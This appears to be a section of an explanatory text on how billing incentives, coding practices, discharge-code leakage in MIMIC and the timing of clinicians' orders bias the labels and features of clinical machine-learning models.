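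In a Finnish study, the link between a condition and death reversed when patients were identified from diagnosis codes instead of clinical notes. In *Identifying health conditions in older adults in textual health records*, Lin, Kuukka and colleagues (2025) studied 102,525 patients who were between 50 and 80 when their records began. They trained a language model to find mentions of falls and incontinence in 10.6 million notes from hospitals, clinics, long-term care and home care, then compared the patients it found with those who had an ICD-10 code. For each source, they calculated a hazard ratio, which is the death rate of patients with the condition divided by that of patients without it, adjusted for age and sex.

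| | Found in notes | Found in codes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with falls | 31,987 | 4,090 |
| Hazard ratio for death, falls | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| Patients with incontinence | 7,059 | 3,873 |
| Hazard ratio for death, incontinence | 1.99 | 0.65 |

Patients with incontinence in their notes died at twice the rate of other patients, while those with an incontinence code died at about two-thirds the rate of patients without one. The lower death rate among coded patients is almost certainly an artefact, because a systematic review, *Urinary Incontinence as a Predictor of Death*, found that urinary incontinence predicts higher mortality, even after adjustment for other risks, and that the link strengthens with severity.

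Lin and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that 78 percent of the patients with a code were still alive at the end of the study. But so were 79 percent of all the patients, so this explains little by itself. Women made up 79 percent of the patients with a code and 57 percent of those found in the notes, but sex can't be the reason either, because the hazard ratio was below 1 for both men (0.61) and women (0.74).

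Another possible explanation is that the comparison group included frail people whose incontinence was recorded only in their notes. These 5,859 people made up about 6 percent of the patients without a code. Even if they died at twice the usual rate, they would raise the group's death rate by about 6 percent, far too little to produce a ratio of 0.65.

The most likely explanation is that the code selects healthier people. Someone fit enough to visit a clinic about incontinence gets a diagnosis code, while a nurse caring for a frail patient at home records it in a note. The small overlap between codes and notes fits this explanation. The language model found 90 percent of the patients with a code for falls but only 31 percent of those with a code for incontinence. That low figure also means the notes are an incomplete standard. In tests on notes labelled by experts, the model found 84 percent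 of the mentions of incontinence, so many of the patients with a code probably had no clear mention of it in their notes.

A model trained on these codes would predict a lower risk of death for patients with a code for incontinence. Its predictions might still be accurate within the same Finnish region, because patients with that code tend to live longer there. But the model could underestimate the risk if it were used where care-home staff enter the same code for their frailest residents.

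### How payment changes the codes

Nobody has shown why SickKids and Stanford code so differently, but payment is a plausible reason. Canadian hospitals have traditionally received most of their money as a yearly budget, so one more code on a child's record makes little difference to their income. Many American insurers, like Medicare, pay a fixed amount per stay for each diagnosis group. The groups often have severity tiers, which pay more if the patient has a complication or a second illness. For example, a birth without complications falls into the lowest tier, but a code for anaemia caused by blood loss can move the stay up a tier.

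An extra diagnosis code often doesn't change a hospital stay's payment group. In *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) removed 20 diagnosis codes, one at a time, from real hospital stays and reran the US software that assigns payment groups. Removing 14 of the codes never changed the group. Removing the code for anaemia from blood loss changed it in 8.6 percent of 1,565 stays, and removing the code for acute kidney failure changed it in 3.6 percent of 2,988.

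The rates are probably low because most of these patients had another diagnosis that put them in the same tier. If so, an extra code raises payment most for patients who have little else wrong with them, such as young women giving birth. The payment incentive would then lead to false codes mainly among fairly healthy patients, which could cause a model to rank patients by risk in the wrong order.

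The financial incentive to record a diagnosis also differs between countries. Chen and colleagues calculated how closely each code was associated with high-paying stays under the American and Taiwanese payment systems. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.40, so a diagnosis that raises payment in the United States may not raise it in Taiwan.

Some insurers have a similar incentive. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans a monthly sum for each member, which rises with the number and seriousness of the member's coded conditions. A plan therefore earns more by finding every chronic disease and having a doctor record it again each year. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding, the use of codes that overstate how ill patients are, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans.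 This incentive means that two people with the same kidney function can have different diagnosis histories because they have different insurers. A model trained mostly on Medicare Advantage members may rate other patients as healthier because their records contain fewer codes.

Hospitals also run documentation drives, in which specialist staff read the notes and ask doctors to record diagnoses they have left out. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that not all documentation departments review maternity cases, but the ones that review them often record anaemia from blood loss, especially after caesareans. The number of anaemia codes can therefore jump in the month when a hospital extends its reviews to the maternity ward. A model trained on records from before and after that month would learn from two different definitions of anaemia under one code.

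### Sepsis codes and hospital rankings

Sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, is the best-known example of a trend in codes without a matching trend in disease. Hospitals earn more from it than from a simple infection. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) counted sepsis cases at 409 hospitals between 2009 and 2014, once from billing codes and once from clinical criteria. The clinical criteria required a blood culture, several days of antibiotics and signs of a failing organ.

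Sepsis became 10.3 percent more common each year when measured by the codes, or about 63 percent over five years, but only 0.6 percent more common each year when measured by the clinical criteria, a change small enough to be chance. Relying on the codes also exaggerated the improvement in survival. Deaths in hospital fell by 7.0 percent a year among patients with the codes, but by 3.3 percent a year among those who met the clinical criteria.

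Both differences would follow if coders had begun to include milder cases. If 30 of 100 patients with sepsis die, mortality is 30 percent. If coders then add 60 patients with milder sepsis, of whom 6 die, mortality drops to 22.5 percent, although nobody's chance of survival has changed. Payment was probably not the only cause, because hospitals were also running campaigns to recognise sepsis earlier, and doctors who look harder for sepsis will document more of it. The clinical criteria also depend on doctors' behaviour, since they miss a patient for whom nobody ordered a blood culture. Even so, when the researchers checked charts, the criteria had a sensitivity of 69.7 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for the codes, and the positive predictive values were similar.

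A model trained to predict sepsis codes from 2009 would therefore predict far too few of them in 2014, even if the patients were just as ill. A model that used the sepsis code to predict death would overestimate the risk in 2014, because by then the code covered milder cases. Retraining either model on recent data would improve its scores against recent codes, but would also build the new coding habits into the model.

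Coding differences can distort hospital comparisons in the same way. A hospital that codes many mild cases of sepsis has a lower death rate among its sepsis patients. If it also records more of those patients' other illnesses, adjusting for how sick they were raises the expected number of deaths, and the hospital looks even better. Talby reports that the rankings of about 200 American hospitals by sepsis mortality changed with the data source, and that 21 of the 50 worst-ranked hospitals moved up. If moving up means leaving the bottom 50, about 37 would have done so had the two rankings been unrelated. The codes carry some information about which hospitals have high mortality, but they are a poor basis for penalising any individual hospital.

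### AI coding tools since 2023

Hospitals have recently begun to use AI to produce diagnosis codes. Some tools turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into a note, and others search the notes and laboratory results for diagnoses to bill. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, published an analysis of the effects in September 2026. From its members' claims, the association estimated that a sharp rise in complex diagnoses had added $942 million to their costs between 2023 and 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), about 70 percent of the sum came from secondary diagnoses that moved a stay into a higher-paying group. The association found significantly more anaemia diagnoses without a corresponding rise in transfusions.

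The September analysis builds on one the association published in March. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in March. The researchers took hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from insurers with about 62 million members, and included only diagnosis groups with severity tiers. They counted a stay as complex if it fell into one of the higher tiers. To estimate the cost, they compared spending in 2024–25 with what the same stays would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. BCBSA put the nationwide cost at roughly $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

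Wennberg and colleagues then looked for hospitals where coding had changed fastest, first across all complex stays and then for anaemia after childbirth.

| | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex stays** | | |
| Tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| **Maternity stays, hospitals where anaemia codes grew by 30% or more** | | |
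| Anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| **Maternity stays, other hospitals** | | |
| Anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The comparison of complex stays is weaker than it looks because the fast-growing hospitals were chosen for their fast growth in coding, so a gap was bound to appear. These hospitals had also started below the others, and some of their growth may have been catching up. The cost estimate has a further weakness because it counts any rise in complex stays as a change in coding, even one caused by sicker patients.

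The transfusion figures partly address that objection. Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusions as relatively flat, but in the hospitals with fast-growing anaemia codes the rate rose by half, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, though the codes tripled. Transfusion is also an imperfect test of whether a woman was anaemic, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron. If the other hospitals' rate of about 8 percent was right, the hospitals with fast-growing codes were missing half their cases in 2022. Going from 4 to 8 percent would then have been an improvement, and only the rise from 8 to 12 percent would need another explanation.

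An audit gives stronger evidence of false codes. At one hospital system where anaemia coding grew unusually fast, the share of maternity stays with the code rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. One of the insurers reviewed charts there with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met established clinical criteria. If those charts were typical, at least 18.8 percent of the system's maternity stays had the code without the condition, and at most 4.7 percent had both. That upper limit is still above the 2.9 percent coded in 2022, so the added codes may include some real cases along with many more false ones. The insurer had a financial interest in the result and picked an extreme case, so the figure should not be applied to other hospitals.

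The evidence that AI caused the change is mostly about timing. The March brief cites press releases and a 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital organisations, 45 percent of which were testing or fully using autonomous coding, but it does not compare hospitals that had the tools with those that did not. Coded severity had also been rising for years before such tools were common. According to *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), the association's vice president of clinical affairs allows that some of the rise may be correct coding, although she thinks upcoding with the help of technology is more likely.

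The American Hospital Association rejected the accusation, replying that the September analysis lacked context and that patients are now older and more complex. In a fact sheet published a month earlier, it had also argued that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving sicker patients in hospital, and that the coding rules have changed. As evidence, it cited a 5 percent rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, calling the index a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's diagnosis groups, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Laboratory values or death rates would be better evidence.

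The companies that sell the tools have a better argument. They believe they are correcting years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). HFMA (2026), an association for healthcare finance staff, reports the same view from an expert on the hospitals' side. The results from SickKids and Stanford make this view credible, since most of the abnormal blood tests there had no diagnosis code, so software could find many more diagnoses without inventing any.

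More complete codes are not necessarily better training labels, though. The insurers' association notes that many of the added diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value. Under the older practice, an anaemia code usually meant that a clinician had thought the anaemia important enough to write down. If software proposes the diagnosis whenever haemoglobin falls below a threshold, and a busy doctor accepts it, the code adds nothing to the blood test result. A developer who wants to predict anaemia that needs treatment would then have a worse label than before.

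The change also affects models already in use. In the hospitals where anaemia codes grew quickly, there was one transfusion for every five anaemia codes in 2022 and one for every ten in 2025. A model trained in 2022 to predict transfusion from the code would now overestimate the need for blood about twofold in women with the code.

Automated coding does not necessarily favour expensive diagnoses. Chen and colleagues tested six research models that assign codes from discharge summaries, and about a third of the models' errors were unsupported extra codes. In the most accurate model, these extra codes were spread almost evenly across diagnoses associated with high and low payments. Commercial products may behave differently, because vendors market them partly as a way to increase revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor that advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent.

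Coding is likely to keep changing. Mehmet Oz, the head of Medicare's agency, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). A developer who trains on records from these years can check each hospital's codes every few months against something that billing affects less. For anaemia, the developer could track the share of patients coded as anaemic who had low haemoglobin. A sudden drop in that share would be a reason to stop using the code as a label.

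## Discharge codes used to predict death in the same hospital stay

Diagnosis codes can also invalidate a model whose training label is accurate. Hospitals rarely misrecord whether a patient died before discharge, so in-hospital death is a much more reliable label than ACS or anaemia. But many models that predict it use codes from the same stay as features, and coders finalise those codes after the patient has gone home or died.

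*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who comes in with abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later his heart stops and he dies. On the first day, when a prediction might help, the only diagnosis available is abdominal pain. A model trained on the finished record is also given the diagnoses of septic shock and cardiac arrest.

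### The MIMIC database

The study uses MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a free database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Thousands of studies have used it, since any researcher can get access by taking a training course and signing a data agreement. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth version, which covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Each hospital stay can have up to 39 diagnosis codes.

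The table that holds these codes has columns for the patient, the stay, the code, the ICD version and a rough order of priority, but none for the time. Its documentation page, MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd*, says that trained staff determine the diagnoses by reading signed notes and that the hospital bills for them on discharge. The page for the older MIMIC-III, MIMIC's *diagnoses icd*, lists the same point about timing first among its important considerations.

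Ramadan and colleagues call these statements explicit warnings against using a stay's codes to predict outcomes in that stay. This slightly overstates the case, because the pages give only the timing of the codes and leave readers to infer that they shouldn't be used this way. A researcher who downloads the table without reading the page sees a list of diagnoses beside each stay and could easily assume that doctors had that list from the start of the stay.

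### Predicting death from codes alone

Ramadan and colleagues used 422,534 stays by 180,640 patients; 8,417 of the stays (2.0 percent) ended in death. They split the stays by admission date, with 70 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing, and removed patients in the training set from the other two sets. The split by date is approximate because MIMIC shifts each patient's dates to protect privacy and gives the true year only to within a three-year range.

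They then trained three standard models: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each code; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The models used only diagnosis codes, with no vital signs, laboratory values or drugs, yet their AUROCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for the random forest and 0.973 for XGBoost. Published models trained on many more kinds of data from the same database had done worse.

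Testing could not reveal the problem because coders had also finalised the test patients' codes after discharge. The problem would be obvious as soon as a hospital installed the model, because every patient's list of codes for the current stay is empty on the first morning. A model with no other features would then give everyone the same score, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

The eight codes with the highest odds ratios in the logistic regression show where the accuracy came from. An odds ratio is the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death when the patient's other codes stay the same.

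| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain (subdural), with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46 to 203 |
| Kidney sclerosis, unspecified | 70 | 44 to 111 |
| Bleeding inside the skull, unspecified | 60 | 33 to 107 |
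| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 |

If a patient's other codes implied a 1 percent risk of death, adding the palliative care code would raise it to about 50 percent. That code usually means that doctors and family already expect the patient to die. Brain death is legally death in the United States, so a model that uses the brain death code is predicting death from a record that the patient died. The two tree-based models also relied on the palliative care code and on a code for do-not-resuscitate orders. The do-not-resuscitate code was the most important feature for XGBoost and the second most important for the random forest.

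Sinusitis and temporary loss of vision are harder to explain. Ramadan and colleagues describe such entries as rare diagnoses that were more common among the patients who died. But chance alone is unlikely to produce an interval of 46 to 203, so it would be worth checking for errors in the team's conversion of ICD-10 codes to ICD-9.

A single leaking code can make death look much easier to predict than it is on the first day. The AUROC of a yes-or-no feature is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that by the time the coders finish, 70 percent of the patients who died and 3 percent of the survivors have a palliative care code. That code alone gives an AUROC of 0.84. If only 5 percent of those who will die and 0.5 percent of those who will survive are receiving palliative care when they arrive, the same information gives an AUROC of 0.52 on the first day.

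These percentages are invented, and the study provides no real ones. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on codes from earlier stays, or on the same codes with the obvious leaks removed. Some of the 0.976 score must come from legitimate information, since people with cancer or heart failure die more often. The experiment shows that a useless model can score very well, but it does not measure how much leakage inflated the score of any published model.

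### Minor diagnoses as a sign of safety

The 17th most important feature for XGBoost was a code for a superficial injury of the cornea, such as a scratch. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record minor conditions when nothing worse is happening, so the code signals a stable patient with a low risk of death. Doctors treating septic shock have more urgent things to document. If this is right, the model has learned how clinicians divide their attention, which is workflow bias. The Finnish patients with an incontinence code may have lived longer for a similar reason.

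The evidence for this reading is weak. XGBoost's importance score measures how much a code improves the model's predictions, but not whether the code raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the corneal code could have raised it. That is also plausible, because sedated patients on ventilators often can't close their eyes fully and can develop corneal injuries. The score is also averaged over only the splits that use the code, so a rare code can rank high because one split improved predictions by chance. Ramadan and colleagues list a fractured shoulder blade in fifth place and spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, in eighth, both ahead of severe sepsis.

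In the August 2025 preprint, where the models also received age and sex, Ramadan and colleagues picked out a different odd code, uncomplicated external haemorrhoids, which was important to the random forest. They offered the same explanation. Anyone with access to MIMIC could test it by comparing death rates among otherwise similar patients with and without the corneal code.

### How many published models use same-stay codes

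To find out how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction models built on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They screened the results in order of citations per year, so that recent papers would not be at a disadvantage. Of 140 articles, 12 were duplicates, 6 could not be obtained and 22 did not build a prediction model. That left 100 studies, 50 for each version of the database. In 92 of them, the model predicted an event during the same hospital stay, such as death, kidney injury or delirium, and 37 of those 92 (40.2 percent) used that stay's diagnosis codes as features.

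The paper's summary reports this as 40.2 percent of published AI models for same-stay outcomes. That is too broad, because the sample covers only frequently cited work on one hospital's data. Even for that work the estimate is imprecise, since 37 out of 92 is compatible with a true share of 31 to 50 percent.

The review recorded whether a study used the codes, but not how much its results depended on them, so the 40 percent figure doesn't show that all of those models are worthless. A model that uses 30 laboratory values and a code for diabetes would probably lose little accuracy if its developers removed the code. But a model that uses every code has the same fault as the three in the experiment.

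The review counted only codes used as features, but discharge codes can also leak information through the choice of patients. Albu and colleagues warn against using discharge codes to define a group such as "cardiac patients" when the model is meant to run from admission. On the first day, the hospital doesn't know which patients will receive a heart code at discharge, so it cannot tell which patients the model applies to.

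It is not known whether models built on private hospital data have the same problem. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that it is at least as common there, because private datasets usually have poorer documentation and outsiders can't rerun the analysis. In the preprint they called it very unlikely that the problem was confined to MIMIC, but in the published version they concede that they have no findings to support their suspicion. However, this kind of leakage is probably more common in papers than in working products, because a hospital team that tries to install its own model will soon notice that the codes are missing when the model needs them. For a private-data model that nobody has installed, readers have little evidence beyond what the paper discloses about the timing of its features.

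### Diagnoses that doctors know on arrival

Defenders of these models can reply that many codes describe conditions doctors know about from the start. A broken leg is obvious in the ambulance, and a patient with diabetes has usually had it for years. Ramadan and colleagues accept this and say developers can safely assume that clinicians know about chronic conditions carried over from previous visits.

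MIMIC's table doesn't separate these diagnoses from the rest. A hip fracture that brought the patient to hospital can have the same code as one from a fall on the ward. A developer could keep only the codes for chronic diseases. This would remove cardiac arrest and brain death but keep chronic diseases that doctors first discovered during the stay.

Codes for chronic diseases may leak information about how the stay went, even when the patient had the disease before admission. If clinicians and coders record minor problems mainly for patients with little else wrong, they may do the same with well-controlled high blood pressure. Whether the code appears would then depend partly on how the stay went. Developers who want to use what doctors knew on arrival should therefore use records made on arrival. Hospitals routinely document and code a separate admission diagnosis, according to *Diagnosis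 Discrepancies and LOS*, and a triage note may also contain the patient's history.

The objection is stronger when the prediction comes later. A model that estimates the risk of readmission runs at the end of the stay, when doctors have made most of the diagnoses. The hospital may not assign the formal codes for another few days, but most of the information behind them is already available.

### Earlier codes, problem lists and present-on-admission flags

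Codes from previous visits are the simplest replacement, because they are in the record before the patient arrives. Ramadan and colleagues add that developers must check that nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer. The main drawback is that 180,640 of the study's 422,534 stays (43 percent) are the patient's first in the data, so there is no earlier stay to take codes from. Outpatient visits can fill some of these gaps. A model also needs to distinguish patients with no recorded illnesses from those the hospital has never seen, or it will treat new patients as healthy.

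A time-stamped problem list would show what clinicians had recorded by a given hour of the current stay. MIMIC doesn't include one, and such lists can be badly incomplete, as they were for the veterans with prostate cancer.

A developer could use present-on-admission flags to keep only the codes for conditions that patients already had at admission, but neither the codes nor the flags exist on the first day, because coders assign the codes later and then add the flags. American hospitals attach a flag to most diagnosis codes on an inpatient claim, with Y for a condition that was present when the doctor ordered the admission and N for one that developed later. MIMIC's diagnosis table doesn't include these flags, so the developer would need other data. The flags also affect payment. According to the *Coding* page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, Medicare withholds the higher rate for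 certain complications that patients acquire in hospital.

A flag also records when the disease began, which can be long before anyone recognised it. The coding rules published by CDC set no deadline for the diagnosis. If a patient comes in with pneumonia and the doctor identifies the bacterium a few days later, the code for that specific pneumonia gets a Y. So does a chronic disease that doctors discover on the last day of the stay. Conditions that develop in the emergency department before the admission order also count as present, so a cardiac arrest there would pass the filter even if the model is meant to run when patients arrive. Codes that describe the circumstances of care rather than a disease can be exempt from flags, and palliative care seems to fit that description. Keeping only the Y codes helps, since it would remove a cardiac arrest on the fifth day, but it leaves in a lot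 of information that wasn't available when the patient arrived.

### Using the time when information reached the record

Ramadan and colleagues recommend choosing features by storage time, which is when an item entered the electronic record, rather than by the time of the event it describes. For example, suppose a nurse takes blood for a culture at eight on Monday morning and the laboratory reports bacteria on Tuesday afternoon. If a developer dates the result to Monday morning, the model learns to use it more than a day before any doctor could.

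Albu and colleagues give the same advice for features but the opposite for outcomes. If the label is kidney injury, it should be dated to when the nurse took the blood sample, because that is when the patient's kidneys were failing. They also warn that the stored time is often when an item was last changed, so developers need to find out what each time stamp means. For codes without a time stamp, their cautious option is to place them at the end of the stay.

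Converting the data to another format can undo this precaution. reprodicu's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT*, a working document for software that converts intensive-care datasets, describes moving the dates of MIMIC's diagnoses from the end of the hospital stay to the end of each intensive-care stay. If a patient leaves intensive care on day 3 and has a cardiac arrest on the ward on day 10, the converted record dates the arrest to day 3. A developer who trusted that date would give the model information from a week later, even while following the rule about time stamps.

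Clinical notes have the same problem as the codes, because notes written shortly before a patient's death mention comfort care and family meetings. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends verifying that each note predates the prediction, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of every stay and again without the last 48. Excluding those hours may also remove the warning signs that the model is supposed to find.

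Ramadan and colleagues propose that papers include a short statement of where each type of feature comes from and when it becomes available. They also advise fixing the moment of prediction before choosing any features, and asking clinicians and hospital IT staff what was actually known by then. Checking this would have caught the problem in the 37 studies with little effort, because MIMIC's documentation page explains when its codes become available.

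Correct timing doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, argue that avoiding leakage takes more than a rule against using information from after the time of prediction. If doctors call in the palliative care team on Tuesday, a model may legitimately use that fact on Wednesday to predict that the patient is likely to die, but the doctors will already know this. Albu and colleagues suggest counting contact with palliative care as part of the outcome, so that the model has to identify these patients before their doctors call in the team. Orders and treatments can reveal a doctor's suspicion in the same way, often within hours of arrival and with accurate time stamps.

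## Laboratory test orders as predictors of survival

When a doctor orders a blood test, the electronic health record stores both the result and the order itself, including its date and hour. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results and the orders predict survival, using 272 common laboratory tests and the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals.

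### Separating the order from the result

All the patients had visited one of the hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and the outcome was whether the records showed them alive in July 2009. Agniel and colleagues had no dates of death, so they followed each patient for three to four years, depending on the date of the last visit. They included every test with a numeric result that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 patients that year, except HIV tests, which they left out for privacy.

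In their first experiment, a model for each test predicted survival from the patient's age, sex and race and whether the patient had had the test, without using the result. Having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86 percent), after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. For 211 of these tests, the tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests showed some of the strongest links. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and a screening test for prostate cancer, the tested patients were more likely to survive. Doctors typically order those tests at routine check-ups, which people often attend when they are fairly well.

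The second experiment compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. For each patient and test, the researchers picked one result at random from the year and looked up the previous one, if any. One model received the value and any flag marking it as high or low. Another received the hour and weekday of the order and, where possible, the time since the previous test. Both also received the patient's age, sex and race.

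### A normal blood count at 4 a.m.

The white blood cell count can rise with infection and fall when the bone marrow fails, but the timing of the test can matter more than the result. About a third of the patients had the test during the year, and 92.9 percent of them survived, compared with about 96 percent of the untested patients. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the tested patients' odds of death were 1.45 times those of the untested patients.

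As expected, survival was higher after a normal count (94.3 percent) than after a low one (86.7 percent) or a high one (87.9 percent). But this pattern could disappear or reverse when the tests took place at different times.

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
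| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. The worry may come from how the patient looks or what the patient has told them, which often has no code in the record. The hour of the test does not affect the patient's health, but an order at that hour is evidence of the doctor's worry, whatever the result. Similarly, a doctor who repeats a count within a day is probably watching a sick patient closely, while a first count in over a year may be part of a check-up.

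Early-morning tests are much more likely to come from patients staying in hospital, but this explained only part of the link between the hour of a test and survival. The rise and fall of some blood values over the day may explain a little more.

### How often timing predicted better than the result

Agniel and colleagues built models from pairs of consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 tests. For 36 of these, neither the timing nor the results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better for 118 (68 percent) of the other 174, and results for 56. In their lists, timing was better for the white cell count, creatinine, glucose and sodium, while the result was better for troponin, lactate, albumin and haemoglobin. The best model used both for 127 of the 210 tests, so timing and results often contain different information.

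Timing owes most of its lead to the interval between tests. The researchers also recorded which single feature predicted survival best for each test.

| Best single feature | One test | Two consecutive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the previous test | not available | 76 |
| Hour of the day | 104 | 47 |
| Day of the week | 14 | 7 |
| Value of the result | 106 | 56 |
| High or low flag | 20 | 12 |
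| None | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 248 | 210 |

With only one test per patient, the result or its flag was the best predictor of survival for 51 percent of tests, and the hour or weekday was best for 48 percent. When the interval between tests was also available, a timing feature was best for 62 percent.

The comparison also favours timing because a sodium value describes one aspect of a patient's body, while the decision to repeat the test at 4 a.m. may reflect everything the doctor knows about the patient. A model given 30 results, the vital signs and the patient's past illnesses could recover much of that knowledge, leaving less for timing to add. Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple to isolate the two kinds of information, so the 68 percent figure doesn't show how much a full hospital model depends on timing.

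Those data are now 20 years old, but sicker patients still have more tests. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) used records of 297,861 participants in All of Us, the American research database. Albumin results were missing for 32.1 percent of the people who went on to develop functional impairment and 51.4 percent of the others. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reported that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, the sickest group had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest. A developer who selects only patients with plenty of data will therefore train on an unusually sick group.

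### Predicting outcomes from the first day's charges

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues tested how well a model could predict hospital outcomes without any test results. Their data came from charges, the itemised records that hospitals use to prepare bills. One heart attack patient's charges for the first day included an ECG, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a bed with a heart monitor. The list contained no results, vital signs or notes, but most doctors could guess the diagnosis from it.

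The researchers used data from 42.9 million hospital stays of more than one day, at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. One model received only personal details such as age, sex and type of insurance. A second also received the circumstances of admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. A third received all of this plus every charge from the first calendar day. The researchers compared the third model with one that Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018, which used full records from two hospitals, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

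| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models trained on full records may get much of their accuracy from clinicians' decisions. They argue that a model has to beat the scores in the first column before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

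When predicting deaths, the charges model makes errors more than twice as often as the full-record model. Given one patient who will die and one who will survive, the charges model ranks them wrongly 11 times in 100 and the full-record model 5 times. The comparison is indirect, because the two models were tested on different patients at different hospitals. The charges model also used less data, since a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges, while the full-record model used 24 hours of data.

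The model that scored 0.89 also used the patient's age and whether the admission was an emergency, so its score doesn't come from orders alone. The researchers report that the models without charges captured most of the predictive signal. A similar score doesn't prove that the full-record model relies on what doctors ordered. Doctors order tests partly because of a patient's blood pressure and breathing, so a model given only those measurements might identify many of the same patients. The researchers couldn't check this because their data contained no measurements.

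Another of their experiments gives better evidence that such models depend on clinicians' thinking. A model trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than one trained on all patients. This makes sense if the meaning of an order depends on the diagnosis. For example, a repeat troponin test is routine after a heart attack, but in a patient with pneumonia it may mean that the clinician has a new worry. However, the researchers selected the heart attack patients by payment group, which, like a discharge code, isn't available on the first day.

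### Scanners and urgent orders in hip X-rays

Removing orders and times from the data doesn't always remove the information, because an image can reveal how the hospital produced it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained image models on hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. From the image alone, the models could identify the scanner model (AUROC 1.00), whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) and whether the patient had a fracture (0.78). The researchers then built a test set in which patients with and without fractures were similar in age, symptoms, scanner, order priority and other recorded details. On this set, the AUROC for fractures fell to 0.52, no better than chance. This failure is avoidable. Gale and colleagues' model, which was trained on Australian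 X-rays and zoomed in on the hip joint, still scored 0.99 after similar balancing, although the researchers had fewer details to balance.

Newer image models have not removed the problem. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) examined large models for brain scans and used an untrained network as a control. As its title states, the site of a scan can be identified even before the network is trained on scans. That doesn't mean a trained model uses the site to make its predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends testing this directly by checking whether the prediction changes when the suspected cue is changed but the clinical content is kept the same.

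### When ordering habits change

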